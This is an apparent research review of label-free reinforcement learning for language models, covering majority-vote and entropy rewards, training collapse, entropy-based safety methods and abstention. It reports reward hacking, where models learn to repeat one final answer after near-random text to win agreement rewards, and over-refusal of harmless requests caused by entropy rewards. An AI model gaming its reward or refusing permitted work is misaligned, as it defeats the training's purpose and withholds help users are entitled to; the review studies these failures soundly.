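| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

On MATH-500, the first model was nearly as accurate as when it was trained on the true answers to the same questions. It also improved on benchmarks it had not trained on.

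Some of the improvement may come from learning to finish an answer within the 3,072-token limit. When the researchers trained a smaller model on the easiest MATH-500 questions, its average response shrank from 2,339 to 624 tokens. Accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest questions but only 17 on the hardest.

Zuo and colleagues attribute the success on hard questions to what they call a "lucky hit". At the start of training on AIME 2024, the vote chose the right answer for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers varied so much that most of them differed from the winning answer and correctly received a reward of 0.

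The percentage of rewards that are correct makes the reward look better than it is. If three of 16 samples share a wrong answer, one is right and the other twelve are wrong in different ways, 75% of the rewards are correct, but every positive reward goes to a wrong answer. In *TRUER*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) audited the rewards in a training run on MATH-500 questions. About 94% of the rewards were correct throughout the run, but in its last part, 82% of the errors were rewards for wrong answers.

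### Comparing the vote with the true labels

A vote among a policy's own answers adds no new information about the question, so the gains need another explanation. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) look for one in how questions in the same batch affect each other. Each update sums the gradients of many questions and applies the result to weights that all the questions share. In batches of 64 to 128, a question's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the policy's output on that question.

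The researchers stored the gradient of every response, which let them compute the update that any reward would have produced from the same samples. They compared updates by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Even two true-label updates from different questions had a cosine of only 0.37 to 0.84, because much of each gradient is specific to its question. Vote updates were about as similar to true-label updates as true-label updates were to each other. After the researchers corrected for the noise from sampling questions, the cosine between vote and true-label updates was 1 within the margin of error on all five models.

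In one batch, the vote chose a wrong answer for 76 questions. A first-order estimate suggests that the update from the whole batch still raised the expected true reward on 82% of those 76, because the effect of the other questions outweighed that of the wrong label.

Wilson and colleagues then corrupted the true labels in two ways. They flipped labels either at random or, for the same share of labels, by a rule that marked the longest correct responses as failures and the shortest incorrect ones as successes. The table gives the corrected cosine with the true-label update.

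| Labels flipped | At random | By response length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Values above 1 are due to sampling error, and the 30% figure for random flips was too noisy to compute a confidence interval. Random flips did not change the direction, but the same number of flips that followed a shared rule eventually reversed it.

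### Why independent errors cancel

True-label gradients share a direction, because skills such as careful algebra help with many questions, so their sum grows roughly in proportion to the batch size once the batch is large. Errors specific to each question point in unrelated directions, so their sum grows only with the square root of the batch size. Similarly, a hundred steps of equal length end a hundred steps from the start if they all go in the same direction, but typically only ten steps away if their directions are random.

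Wilson and colleagues express this as a formula for misdirection, the length of the sideways part of the update divided by the length of the true-label update:

misdirection² = ε · (s_e²/s_g²) · [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g].

B is the number of questions in the batch, ε is the share with wrong labels, and s_e and s_g are the typical sizes of an error and of a true-label gradient. ρ_e is the average alignment between pairs of errors, and ρ_g is the same for true-label gradients. The next table assumes that 30% of labels are wrong, that errors and true-label gradients are equally large, and that ρ_g is 0.02, about what the researchers measured on one model. For shared errors, ρ_e is 0.1.

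| Batch size | Misdirection, independent errors | Misdirection, shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.67 |

Larger batches average out the independent errors but not the shared ones. If a fraction ε of the labels are flipped independently, the expected update also shrinks to 1 − 2ε of its length, or 40% when 30% of the labels are wrong. This has much the same effect as lowering the learning rate.

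The errors of the majority vote were about as unrelated as those of a random reward. In a training run on Qwen3-4B-Base, the policy also improved on questions outside the training set. Of 66 hard questions on which the starting model's majority answer was wrong, 13 had a correct majority answer after 20 training steps, about three times as many as resampling the starting model would produce by chance.

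Vote training and training on true labels produced different results even though their update directions matched. On all of MATH-500, the accuracy of a 64-sample vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after 20 steps of vote training, but to 84.5% after 20 steps on true labels. The researchers could not explain the gap by individual updates pointing in the wrong direction, and doubling the batch size did not close it.

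### Collapse and lock-in

Training for longer can undo the gains. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 competition problems. At first, its accuracy on other tests rose as fast as with true labels. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward from voting jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost any question. This is reward hacking, since the model earns the maximum reward when all its samples agree.

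He and colleagues found the same rise and fall when they varied the temperature, batch size, KL coefficient and number of samples. Their most stable settings only delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps.

A policy can also settle permanently on a wrong answer to one question without collapsing on others. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) predict before training starts which answer will win. They used ten-option questions that the model answers with one letter, and counted a question as locked once a letter's probability reached 95%. In the sets of questions they kept training on for 300 steps, no other answer overtook the winner on any of the 1,792 locked questions.

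Chance matters only early on. When two answers start out close, a few lucky groups of samples can put the runner-up ahead, after which the reward widens its lead. In the simplest version of the theory, each answer's logit (its unnormalised log-probability) changes independently of the others, and

P(runner-up wins) = P(Z > gap / (σ√η)),

where Z is a standard normal variable, gap is the initial difference between the two logits, η is the effective step size and σ measures the noise from voting. In the researchers' illustration, with groups of eight and η = 0.02, the runner-up wins 30% of the time. With steps a quarter as large, the formula gives about 15%. Smaller steps thus protect the initial favourite, whether it is right or wrong.

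This simple formula predicted real training badly, because lowering one answer's logit in a network also changes the others. Hwang and colleagues measured these side effects before training and included them in a simulation of the votes. The simulated probabilities had a mean squared error 0.057 to 0.084 lower than a logistic model fitted to the actual outcomes. Because the simulation used no outcomes, this is strong evidence that the starting state largely determines the odds. The experiments covered only single-letter answers, with no written reasoning, KL penalty or exploration bonus.

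### Reconciling the two sets of results

Wilson and colleagues measured how a batch changes the whole policy, while Hwang and colleagues measured what happens to the answer to a question that appears in every update. Both effects can occur in one run. He and colleagues trained a model on 32 questions chosen because its majority answer was usually wrong. After 100 steps, the votes on these questions were consistently wrong, but the model had become more accurate on two other mathematics tests. It was a Qwen model, and these can improve even when rewards are unrelated to correctness, so the result does not show that the wrong votes contained useful information.

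Repetition explains lock-in because the same error returns at every step and accumulates. This happens even in a varied batch, where each question contributes little, if the same question keeps coming back. Other questions can still change the outcome. When Hwang and colleagues trained on 64 questions together, the initially favoured answer won on 68% of them, compared with 83% when they trained on each question alone.

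He et al. trained on sets of 32 to 16,384 questions for 600 steps, with 32 questions per step. Training stayed stable on sets of up to 128 questions, but the policy collapsed on sets of 512 or more. Each question came up 600 times in the smallest set and about once in the largest, so repetition doesn't explain the collapse.

A likely reason is that a policy can reach agreement on a few questions by memorising an answer to each. On thousands of questions, it is easier to learn a habit that applies to all of them, such as always giving the same final answer. That habit is rewarded on every question, so the updates that reinforce it add up even across a varied batch. He and colleagues similarly suggest that small sets cause only local changes. After 600 steps, the policy's KL divergence from the reference model was 0.057 with 32 questions and about twice that with 512. *Collective Dynamics of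 Self-Reinforcement* (2026) derives a size threshold for collapse from how questions influence each other through shared weights.

Wilson and colleagues made their favourable measurements on large batches of 256 questions and in the first 20 steps, long before the reported collapses. Their data contain two early warnings. Errors from different steps had an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward, so they accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The share of responses with a readable final answer also fell, from 84% at step 8 to 75% at step 20.

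Voting is therefore safest for short runs on large batches of varied questions, and for small sets where locking in a wrong answer does little harm. It is least safe when the policy makes a systematic error that affects many questions, because the votes will then repeat it across the batch.

### Rewarding confidence instead of votes

Some methods skip the vote and reward the policy's confidence in its own text. He and colleagues compared four such rewards with majority voting, and each has its own loophole:

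- **Probability of the whole response.** This is a product over tokens, so it favours short responses. Ten tokens at 90% each have a joint probability of 35%, while two have 81%. The trained model's answers became too brief.
- **Low average entropy or high average log-probability.** Repeating a predictable phrase improves either average, and the trained models filled their responses with repetition.
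- **Self-certainty.** This measures how far each next-token distribution is from uniform. Along with majority voting, it degraded most slowly.

Confidence rewards favour the same kind of response on every question, so their errors are shared across questions. Wilson and colleagues compared the update from a length-adjusted self-certainty reward with the update from true labels. The corrected cosine between the two was 0.94 to 0.97 on Qwen models but only 0.76 to 0.79 on two Llama models.

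Averages over a whole response also contain little information about the answer. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) found that excluding the answer token from chains averaging 602 tokens changed the mean entropy by only 0.0005 nats. A reward based on that average mostly measures how fluent the text is.

### Exploration

An exploration bonus rewards rare answers to stop the policy from collapsing onto one. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how large the bonus must be. Suppose 15 of 16 samples agree, and each sample gets a bonus of −c times the logarithm of its answer's share. The sixteenth sample gets 2.77c, while each of the others gets 1 for matching the majority plus a bonus of 0.06c. The sixteenth has the higher reward only if c exceeds 0.37, which is 1/ln(G − 1) for a group of G = 16. If the developer adds the bonus after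 GRPO's division instead of before it, c must be two to three times larger.

The researchers prove that exploration that treats all answers alike doesn't change how the answers rank. It can keep the right answer among the samples but can't move that answer ahead of a wrong majority. When they trained a small model on MATH-500, the bonus raised the chance that at least one of 32 samples was right but lowered the accuracy of single answers. That trade is worthwhile only if something else will choose among the samples.

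### Checking answers with tools

Outside evidence can correct a wrong majority. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026), a language model translates each solution into a Python program, runs it and compares the output with the solution's answer. Solutions that pass get extra votes. In the example with ten wrong answers and five right ones, if only the right ones pass, they win as long as each counts for more than two votes. The advantages are then the same as with the true label.

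Across five small models, this raised average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 to 2.9 points over plain voting. The relative gain on MATH-500 grew from 0.2% on the easiest questions to 4.3% on the hardest, where the majority answer is more often wrong. A program copied from a solution will catch arithmetic mistakes, but it may repeat a misreading of the question.

Shen and colleagues instead trained a checker on a small set of labelled questions, concentrating on common wrong answers and uncommon right ones. When the model trains on other questions, the checker examines its most common answer, tries the second most common if it rejects the first, and gives no reward if it rejects both. On the same 92,160 responses, the checker removed 73.1% of the rewards that voting gave to wrong answers, and gave 97.9% as many rewards for correct answers as voting did. Accuracy improved in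 all nine combinations of model, checker and benchmark. Unlike voting, the method requires some labelled questions.

Other proposals change which parts of a response the reward can affect, or where the reward comes from. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) still bases the reward on voting but excludes the final answer's tokens from the update, so that training acts on the reasoning. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compares answers across different views of the same data and separates the reward from the current policy. This separation has a drawback if the labels become outdated. Wilson and colleagues found that votes from a frozen copy of the starting model were nearly as accurate as votes from the current model but reproduced far less of the update that true labels would give.

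### Filtering by agreement

Training only on questions with strong agreement is the easiest remedy. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) sets a strict threshold for positive rewards and gives unlikely answers negative labels, because weak majorities can amplify noise. Wang and colleagues make updates more cautious when votes are scattered, and their method matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 settings.

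Both address votes that a new sample might overturn, but, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, neither can detect a decisive majority for a wrong answer. A threshold of 75% would exclude the example with ten wrong answers out of 16 but admit a question with 15 wrong answers out of 16. It would also discard the evenly split groups, which influence training most. In Shen and colleagues' audit, filters based on vote margin kept fewer correct rewards than the trained checker did when both removed a similar number of false ones.

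Bahuguna tested how well agreement shows where voting helps, using 198 GPQA questions with 64 samples each. Compared with a single answer, voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B, though some of these losses were very small. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. A developer who looked only at the average would miss how often voting lowered accuracy on individual questions.

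On the questions where a model's answers agreed most, the majority answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and only 28.6% for Llama. Llama's majority answer was right more often on its low-agreement questions. Bahuguna also tried accepting the majority answer from a few samples when they agreed and taking a full vote otherwise. None of the 22 settings meaningfully improved on always taking the full vote. These experiments involved no training, but a filter for training would also select questions by agreement.

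The probability Qwen assigned to its chosen answer letter was no better at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. Across all questions, right answers were 5.9 percentage points more likely than wrong ones to have very high confidence. Within questions, the difference was −1.4 points (95% interval −5.0 to +2.2). Weighting each vote by this confidence is therefore unlikely to make a correct minority answer win.

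## Treating confidence as a sign of safety

Rewarding confidence fails in mathematics when the model gives wrong answers with high confidence. The reward seems better suited to harmful requests, because developers have already trained most chat models to refuse them. If a model has been trained far more on refusing than on helping with crimes, its refusals should be more predictable than its harmful answers. A developer could then reward predictability without using safety labels.

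### Rewarding predictable responses

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, built a training method on this idea, called Safety Instincts Reinforcement Learning. It gives a response *y* of T tokens the reward

r(x, y) = −(H₁ + H₂ + … + H_T) / T,

where H₁ is the entropy of the policy's distribution over the first token, H₂ over the second, and so on. This entropy describes the policy's choice of words, unlike the entropy in the earlier three-response example, which described a classifier's verdict. He and colleagues list the same formula for two methods of training reasoning models, so nothing in it is specific to safety. The policy writes four responses to each prompt, and GRPO makes the ones with below-average entropy more likely.

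The researchers ran 1,000 jailbreak attempts on four instruction-tuned models and compared the entropy of safe and harmful responses. They then trained each model for 30 steps on about 15,000 unlabelled prompts from a safety dataset, and tested it on 100 harmful requests disguised with 20 kinds of attack.

| Model | Mean entropy, safe responses | Mean entropy, harmful responses | Attacks resisted before training | Attacks resisted after training |
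|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 1.161 | 84.3% | 99.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.668 | 1.158 | 95.6% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.911 | 1.413 | 84.7% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.651 | 1.016 | 82.8% | 99.9% |

Direct preference optimisation on labelled pairs made the models nearly as safe, at 96.0% to 98.2%, but reduced their general ability more. Llama-3.1-8B's AlpacaEval score fell from 50.0% to 31.7% with that method and rose to 51.9% with the entropy reward. The entropy reward was weakest against an attack that searched for prompts suited to the trained model. The Qwen models resisted that attack only 71% to 89% of the time.

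Reversing the reward cut Llama-3.1-8B's resistance from 84.3% to 72.1%, while a random reward left it at 85.2%, so the direction of the reward matters. The exact formula matters less, since rewarding low perplexity (a high average probability for the tokens chosen) gave 98.7% resistance.

One of the scoring methods recognised refusals by stock phrases such as "I cannot", which favours a method that trains models to use them. Language-model judges also ranked the entropy reward first, so this bias can't explain the whole result.

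The entropy signal is modest. The gaps in the table are 0.58 to 1.02 standard deviations. If both groups of entropies are normally distributed with equal spread, the AUC is 0.66 to 0.76, with the weakest model only just above the 0.65 cut-off discussed earlier. These figures also pool many prompts, whereas GRPO compares responses to the same prompt. Training probably achieves more than one would expect from such a signal because refusals to different requests use the same few phrases, so the updates that favour them add up.

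The same property causes needless refusals. A stock refusal is likely to be predictable even when the request is harmless, and the reward doesn't discourage it. After about 30 steps, safety hardly improved, but the models refused harmless questions more often and got worse at mathematics. Weakening the KL penalty tenfold raised resistance to 99.7% but lowered the score on a test of general reasoning by 5.6 points. A developer must therefore decide when to stop training by checking how the model handles ordinary requests, because the reward doesn't measure this.

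### What the reward assumes about the starting model

Shen and colleagues state that their method starts from an aligned model. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of training without human labels, gives two conditions for entropy rewards in reasoning: the starting model must already give good solutions reasonably often, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the given problems. For safety, the starting model must already refuse harmful requests sometimes, and its refusals must be more predictable than its harmful answers.

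The second condition determines the direction of training. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two kinds of response differ in entropy by 0.684. If β is 0.25 and the entropies stay fixed, the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective multiplies the odds of the more predictable kind by exp(0.684/0.25), or about 15.

| More predictable response | Refusals before training | Refusals at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
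| Refusal | 80% | 98% |
| Refusal | 20% | 79% |
| Harmful answer | 80% | 21% |
| Harmful answer | 20% | 2% |

If a policy usually refuses harmful requests in varied and thoughtful wording, but its harmful answers follow a template, training that rewards predictable responses would lead it to comply with most harmful requests. A majority vote would instead strengthen the refusals, because it rewards the most common response. Real training would also widen the gap in entropy between refusals and harmful answers, since each update makes the favoured response more predictable.

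Shen and colleagues tested only models with safety training, so their results don't cover the cases where harmful answers are more predictable. The nearest evidence is from *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026), where majority voting on jailbreak prompts mostly strengthened refusals but raised one model's rate of harmful answers from 82% to 94%.

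Other measurements suggest that low entropy results from training in general. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) followed one model through its training and found that direct preference optimisation cut its average token entropy by 34% on 200 questions. In *Beyond SFT* (2025), reinforcement learning for safety lowered a reasoning model's entropy on unsafe prompts from 0.24 to 0.09, measured at the words where it reconsiders its reasoning. Safety training can therefore make a model more confident, but so can other training, and a model trained on harmful answers might well give them confidently.

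### Low entropy as a moment to intervene

Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, treat low entropy as a reason to interrupt the model. Their method, SafeRemind, works on reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. At the end of each line of reasoning, SafeRemind calculates the entropy of the next token. If it is below 0.5, SafeRemind inserts a reminder to consider whether the request is harmful, and the model continues from there. By default it adds at most one reminder per response, and it doesn't change the model's weights.

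The idea came from an analysis of where models question whether a request is safe. Safe responses often contained such a question, for example whether the request broke a safety policy, and unsafe responses almost never did. Entropy averaged 1.296 just before these questions and 1.473 before other passages. Kim and colleagues conclude that low entropy marks a point where the model has committed to a course, which may be safe or harmful. Average entropy was nearly the same before safe passages (1.482) and harmful ones (1.451), which fits their claim that the course may be either. Their claim that low entropy marks commitment is less secure. The threshold of 0.5 for reminders is far below 1.296, so the reminders arrive at much more predictable points than those where the models typically questioned themselves.

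SafeRemind adds a safety reminder to a model's reasoning when entropy is low. For DeepSeek-R1 7B, one of five models tested, it raised the share of responses to harmful requests that Llama Guard 3 judged safe from 53% to 90%, but refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 4.4% to 19.2%. Adding a reminder every time made 100% of responses safe, but the model then refused 31.6% of harmless requests, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 79.6%, compared with 86.2% under SafeRemind. The safety gain therefore comes mostly from the reminder, while the entropy trigger limits the added refusals and the loss of accuracy. Testing equally frequent reminders at random line ends would show whether reminders work better when entropy is low.

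| | Safety Instincts | SafeRemind |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy measured | Average over the whole response | Next token after a line of reasoning |
| When | During training, after each response | During use, before the answer |
| Effect of low entropy | Higher reward | A reminder |
| Needed for success | Refusals are more predictable than harmful answers | Reminders redirect harmful reasoning and rarely disturb harmless reasoning |

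SafeRemind and Safety Instincts can both work despite interpreting low entropy differently, because SafeRemind doesn't depend on entropy being related to harm. If the model is already going to refuse, the reminder changes little. Safety Instincts has no similar safeguard, so a confident harmful answer gets the full reward.

The measurements also differ enough that the same response can count as uncertain in the first method and confident in the second. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that entropy is low where a model completes a common phrase or follows a template, and that averaging over a long text hides these dips. If 90 tokens have an entropy of 1.28 and ten have 0.1, the average is 1.16, which is typical of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B. But any of the ten low-entropy tokens could trigger a reminder in the second method.

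A developer can't apply either method's interpretation of confidence to the other. For example, turning SafeRemind's trigger into a training penalty on low entropy would resemble the reversed reward that made Llama-3.1-8B less safe.

### A robot that avoided uncertainty and hit more obstacles

Zhaohui Wang's *Learning from World Feedback*, the source of the cut-offs for accepting a signal, tested uncertainty as a measure of danger in a setting where nobody had trained the model to be confident about safe behaviour. A simulated robot crosses a ten-metre-square arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, which it detects with a laser range sensor. At each step, a planner samples 50 sequences of ten actions and uses a learned model to predict where each one leads. It carries out the first action of the sequence with the lowest cost:

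cost = distance to the goal + a small charge for effort + λ · risk.

Wang kept the prediction model and the planner fixed, changed only the risk term, and ran every version on the same 200 layouts. The four risk terms were:

- **Model uncertainty:** how much several predictions of the same route disagree.
- **Collision predictor:** the output of a small network trained on about 50,000 past steps, labelled by whether a collision followed.
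- **Time to collision:** how soon the route comes within 0.4 metres of an obstacle.
- **Distance:** how close the route comes to any obstacle, based on the positions the sensor currently reports.

| Risk term | Collisions, λ = 0 | Collisions, λ = 1 | Collisions, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model uncertainty | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Collision predictor | 26% | 16% | 14% |
| Time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% |
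| Distance | 26% | 4% | 1% |

At λ = 5, the difference between the uncertainty penalty and the collision predictor is too large to attribute to chance (p < 0.0001). The rise from 26% to 34% (52 to 68 collisions) is less certain, with p ≈ 0.08 in a test that treats the two sets of runs as independent. A real effect is more likely because collisions increased steadily with λ and still rose when Wang changed the scale of the penalty by half in either direction.

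Without a risk term, the planner's cost doesn't account for obstacles, so any signal that locates them should help. The distance sensor's perfect AUC is nearly true by definition, because a collision is a distance of zero. The collision predictor is the fairer comparison, since it had to learn from past outcomes which situations were dangerous. These figures cover only collisions, and a robot can avoid collisions by making less progress towards its goal. Wang warns that too heavy a penalty has this effect.

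### Why uncertainty and danger lay in different places

The prediction model was least certain in open areas where it had little data, and more certain about obstacles that the sensor had already picked up. A wall is easy to predict and dangerous to drive into. Wang measured how uncertainty correlated with closeness to obstacles in different parts of the arena:

- In open space, the correlation was 0.04.
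- Near fixed obstacles, it was 0.21.
- Near moving obstacles, it was −0.06.

According to Wang, the penalty pushed the robot out of open but unpredictable space and into narrow, predictable corridors. The negative correlation between uncertainty and danger near moving obstacles fits this explanation but is too weak to prove it. Over all states the correlation was slightly positive, so uncertainty was nearly unrelated to danger and was not a reliable sign of safety. But the planner compares 50 routes from one position, not distant parts of the arena, so the relevant figure would be the correlation among those routes. Similarly, a reward model needs to be accurate when comparing responses to the same prompt.

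Wang limits the claim to cases where the robot can't observe everything and where a small change of course can turn a safe route into a collision. Uncertainty penalties were originally meant to keep a planner from exploiting errors in its prediction model, and they can do that without locating obstacles.

### Does the result extend to language models?

Wang argues that the lesson applies directly to language models, with token entropy replacing model uncertainty and harm labels replacing collisions. The experiment included no language model, but Safety Instincts partly tests this claim by penalising token entropy. If entropy were as unrelated to harm as the robot's uncertainty was to collisions, the penalty should have done little for safety. But it made four aligned models much safer, and when Shen and colleagues reversed the reward for two models, both became less safe.

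The analogy fails here because safety training had given those models many well-practised refusals, while the robot's prediction model had learned only to predict movement. Token entropy also measures uncertainty about the policy's own next word, whereas the robot's uncertainty was about the consequences of an action. The robot's planner could only choose among routes, but a policy in training can lower its entropy by repeating itself, as happened in the mathematics experiments.

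Wang's more cautious claim, that token entropy isn't a safety signal by default, still holds after the comparison. The boundary between safe and dangerous answers is also still sharp. One wrong digit in a medicine's dose can make an answer dangerous, but in a 500-token response, a change of 1 nat in that digit's entropy would change the average entropy by only 0.002 nats.

### Uncertainty in models with emergent misalignment

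Fine-tuning can undo the earlier training that Safety Instincts relies on. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples also starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* describes the resulting answers as stereotypically "evil" and reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict the effect.

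*What do Uncertainty Lens tell about Emergent Misalignment?*, a paper at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, found that misaligned models were significantly more uncertain than the originals. A control model fine-tuned on harmless data was similarly uncertain, which suggests that the increase comes from the change of subject matter rather than from misalignment. The finding is therefore weak evidence for treating confidence as a sign of safety, since an alarm triggered by high uncertainty would flag the harmless model too.

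The misaligned models' token entropies did have a higher lag-1 autocorrelation, which measures how closely each value resembles the one before it. The sequences 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 have the same average, but their autocorrelations are 0.5 and −0.83. The paper interprets long runs of high entropy as hesitation between aligned and misaligned behaviour, since hesitation over wording would come and go from one token to the next. Other kinds of sustained doubt, such as a long passage on an unfamiliar subject, could produce similar runs. Safety Instincts bases its reward on an average over the response, which can't detect this pattern.

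We also can't tell from a misaligned model's higher overall uncertainty which of its responses are more predictable. If its "evil" answers are stereotyped in wording as well as content, a reward for low entropy could strengthen them even though the model has become less confident on average.

### When confidence can stand in for safety

Confidence is a usable sign of safety when the policy's safe responses to the training prompts are more predictable than its harmful ones. A developer can check this with the within-prompt test described earlier, which pairs safe and harmful responses to the same prompt. The safe response should have lower entropy in clearly more than half of the pairs.

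The check should include harmless requests that sound dangerous, with the helpful answer as the desired response. An entropy reward may well favour refusing these requests. If it does, the developer needs a separate reward for helpfulness or a very short training run. As with other signals, the developer needs to repeat the check as the policy changes, including after later fine-tuning.

Pretrained models without safety training are likely to fail the test because they have learned few refusals. Even a well-aligned model may fail it on some requests. For example, genuine security warnings from banks follow a template, so a fake one may be among the most predictable texts the model can write.

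## Refusing harmful requests and abstaining when unsure

A safety refusal depends on what someone could do with a good answer, while an abstention depends on how likely the answer is to be good. A developer might overlook this difference and train both with a single score, because both may begin with "I'm sorry, but I can't".

### Selective prediction

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold, as Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Suppose a model answers five questions, and its answers, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Lowering the threshold one answer at a time gives this risk–coverage curve:

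| Coverage | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective risk | 0% | 0% | 33% | 25% | 40% |

The average of the five error rates, about 0.20, is the area under the curve. A lower area means the model's mistakes are concentrated among its least confident answers.

The curve shows the available trade-offs, and Chow's rule is a way to choose among them. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) traces the rule to a 1957 paper by Chow, which gives abstaining a fixed penalty. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and d for abstaining, an answer that is right with probability p has an expected penalty of 1 − p, so the model should answer when p is above 1 − d. With d = 0.25, the threshold is 0.75.

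### A reward for abstaining

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn the rule into a score. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is above t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model with 60% confidence expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should abstain, while one with 80% confidence expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2 and should answer. (The paper gives the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, which is a slip. A penalty of 2 would set the threshold at 0.67.)

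Ordinary grading corresponds to t = 0. Wrong answers lose no points, so a guess never scores worse than an abstention. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know".

The 2026 version, published in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, uses a different scale. According to Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns t and a wrong answer earns 0. Each score is t plus (1 − t) times the old one, so the threshold is the same. In KL-penalised training at t = 0.75, however, the new scale would shrink every reward gap to a quarter of its old size, which has the same effect as quadrupling β.

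Many training methods instead give +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this fixes the confidence threshold for answering at 0.5, whatever the questions are about.

### Four requests and one merged score

Suppose a developer has a model refuse any request with a harm probability above 0.1 and abstain on any other question when its confidence is below 0.75. A colleague proposes a simpler rule based on a single "risk" score, the average of the harm probability and the probability of a wrong answer.

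| Request | Harm probability | Confidence | Right response | Merged score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling point of water at sea level | 0.01 | 0.99 | Answer | 0.01 |
| Year in which an obscure medieval poet died | 0.01 | 0.05 | Abstain | 0.48 |
| How to build a pipe bomb | 0.90 | 0.94 | Refuse | 0.48 |
| How to make a rare nerve agent | 0.90 | 0.10 | Refuse | 0.90 |

The requests about the poet and the pipe bomb have the same merged score. With a threshold of 0.5, the model invents a date for the poet and gives accurate instructions for the bomb. With a threshold of 0.3, it declines both, but the score doesn't show whether the reason was uncertainty or harm. This matters if the system responds to abstentions by searching the web or asking a stronger model, which would help with the poet but would also find the bomb instructions that the model should withhold.

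Low confidence is a poor reason to refuse a dangerous request, such as one for a nerve agent recipe. A model that declines only because it doesn't know the recipe may comply once someone trains it on more chemistry or gives it a textbook.

Changing the threshold can't fix the merged score. Suppose one request has a harm probability of 0.20 and the model can answer it with 99% confidence, while a second request is harmless and the model can answer it with 78% confidence. Under the developer's limits, the model must refuse the first and answer the second. But their merged scores are 0.105 and 0.11, so any threshold that blocks the first also blocks the second.

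### When a wrong answer does harm

A measure of harm should include uncertainty when a mistake would itself hurt someone. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner whose dog has been prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and who asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. A 10 kg dog needs 50 mg and a 30 kg dog needs 150 mg. The request is innocent, so there is no reason for a guard model to flag it, but a wrong guess could triple the dose.

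For a request like this, expected harm has two parts:

expected harm = (probability of misuse × severity of misuse) + (probability of error × severity of an error).

For the pipe bomb, most of the expected harm is in the first part, and more accurate instructions don't reduce that part. For the dog, nearly all the expected harm is in the second part. For the poet, both parts are close to zero, and the reason to abstain is that a made-up date is useless.

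The severity of an error also sets the confidence threshold. If a right answer has a value of 1 and a wrong one has a value of −L, answering is worthwhile above a confidence of L/(1 + L). L might be 1 for a wrong film release date, which gives a threshold of 0.5, and 99 for a wrong dose, which gives 0.99. At 95% confidence, the expected value of answering is +0.9 for the film and −4 for the dose. The two separate limits in the earlier example would allow the answer about the dose, because its harm probability is low and its confidence is above 0.75.

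Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty might reflect likely real-world harm, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. A developer could still set a few penalty levels, with a stricter one for medicine than for trivia. In the dog's case, the best response is to ask for her weight, because training can't reveal it.

### What reasoning training does to abstention

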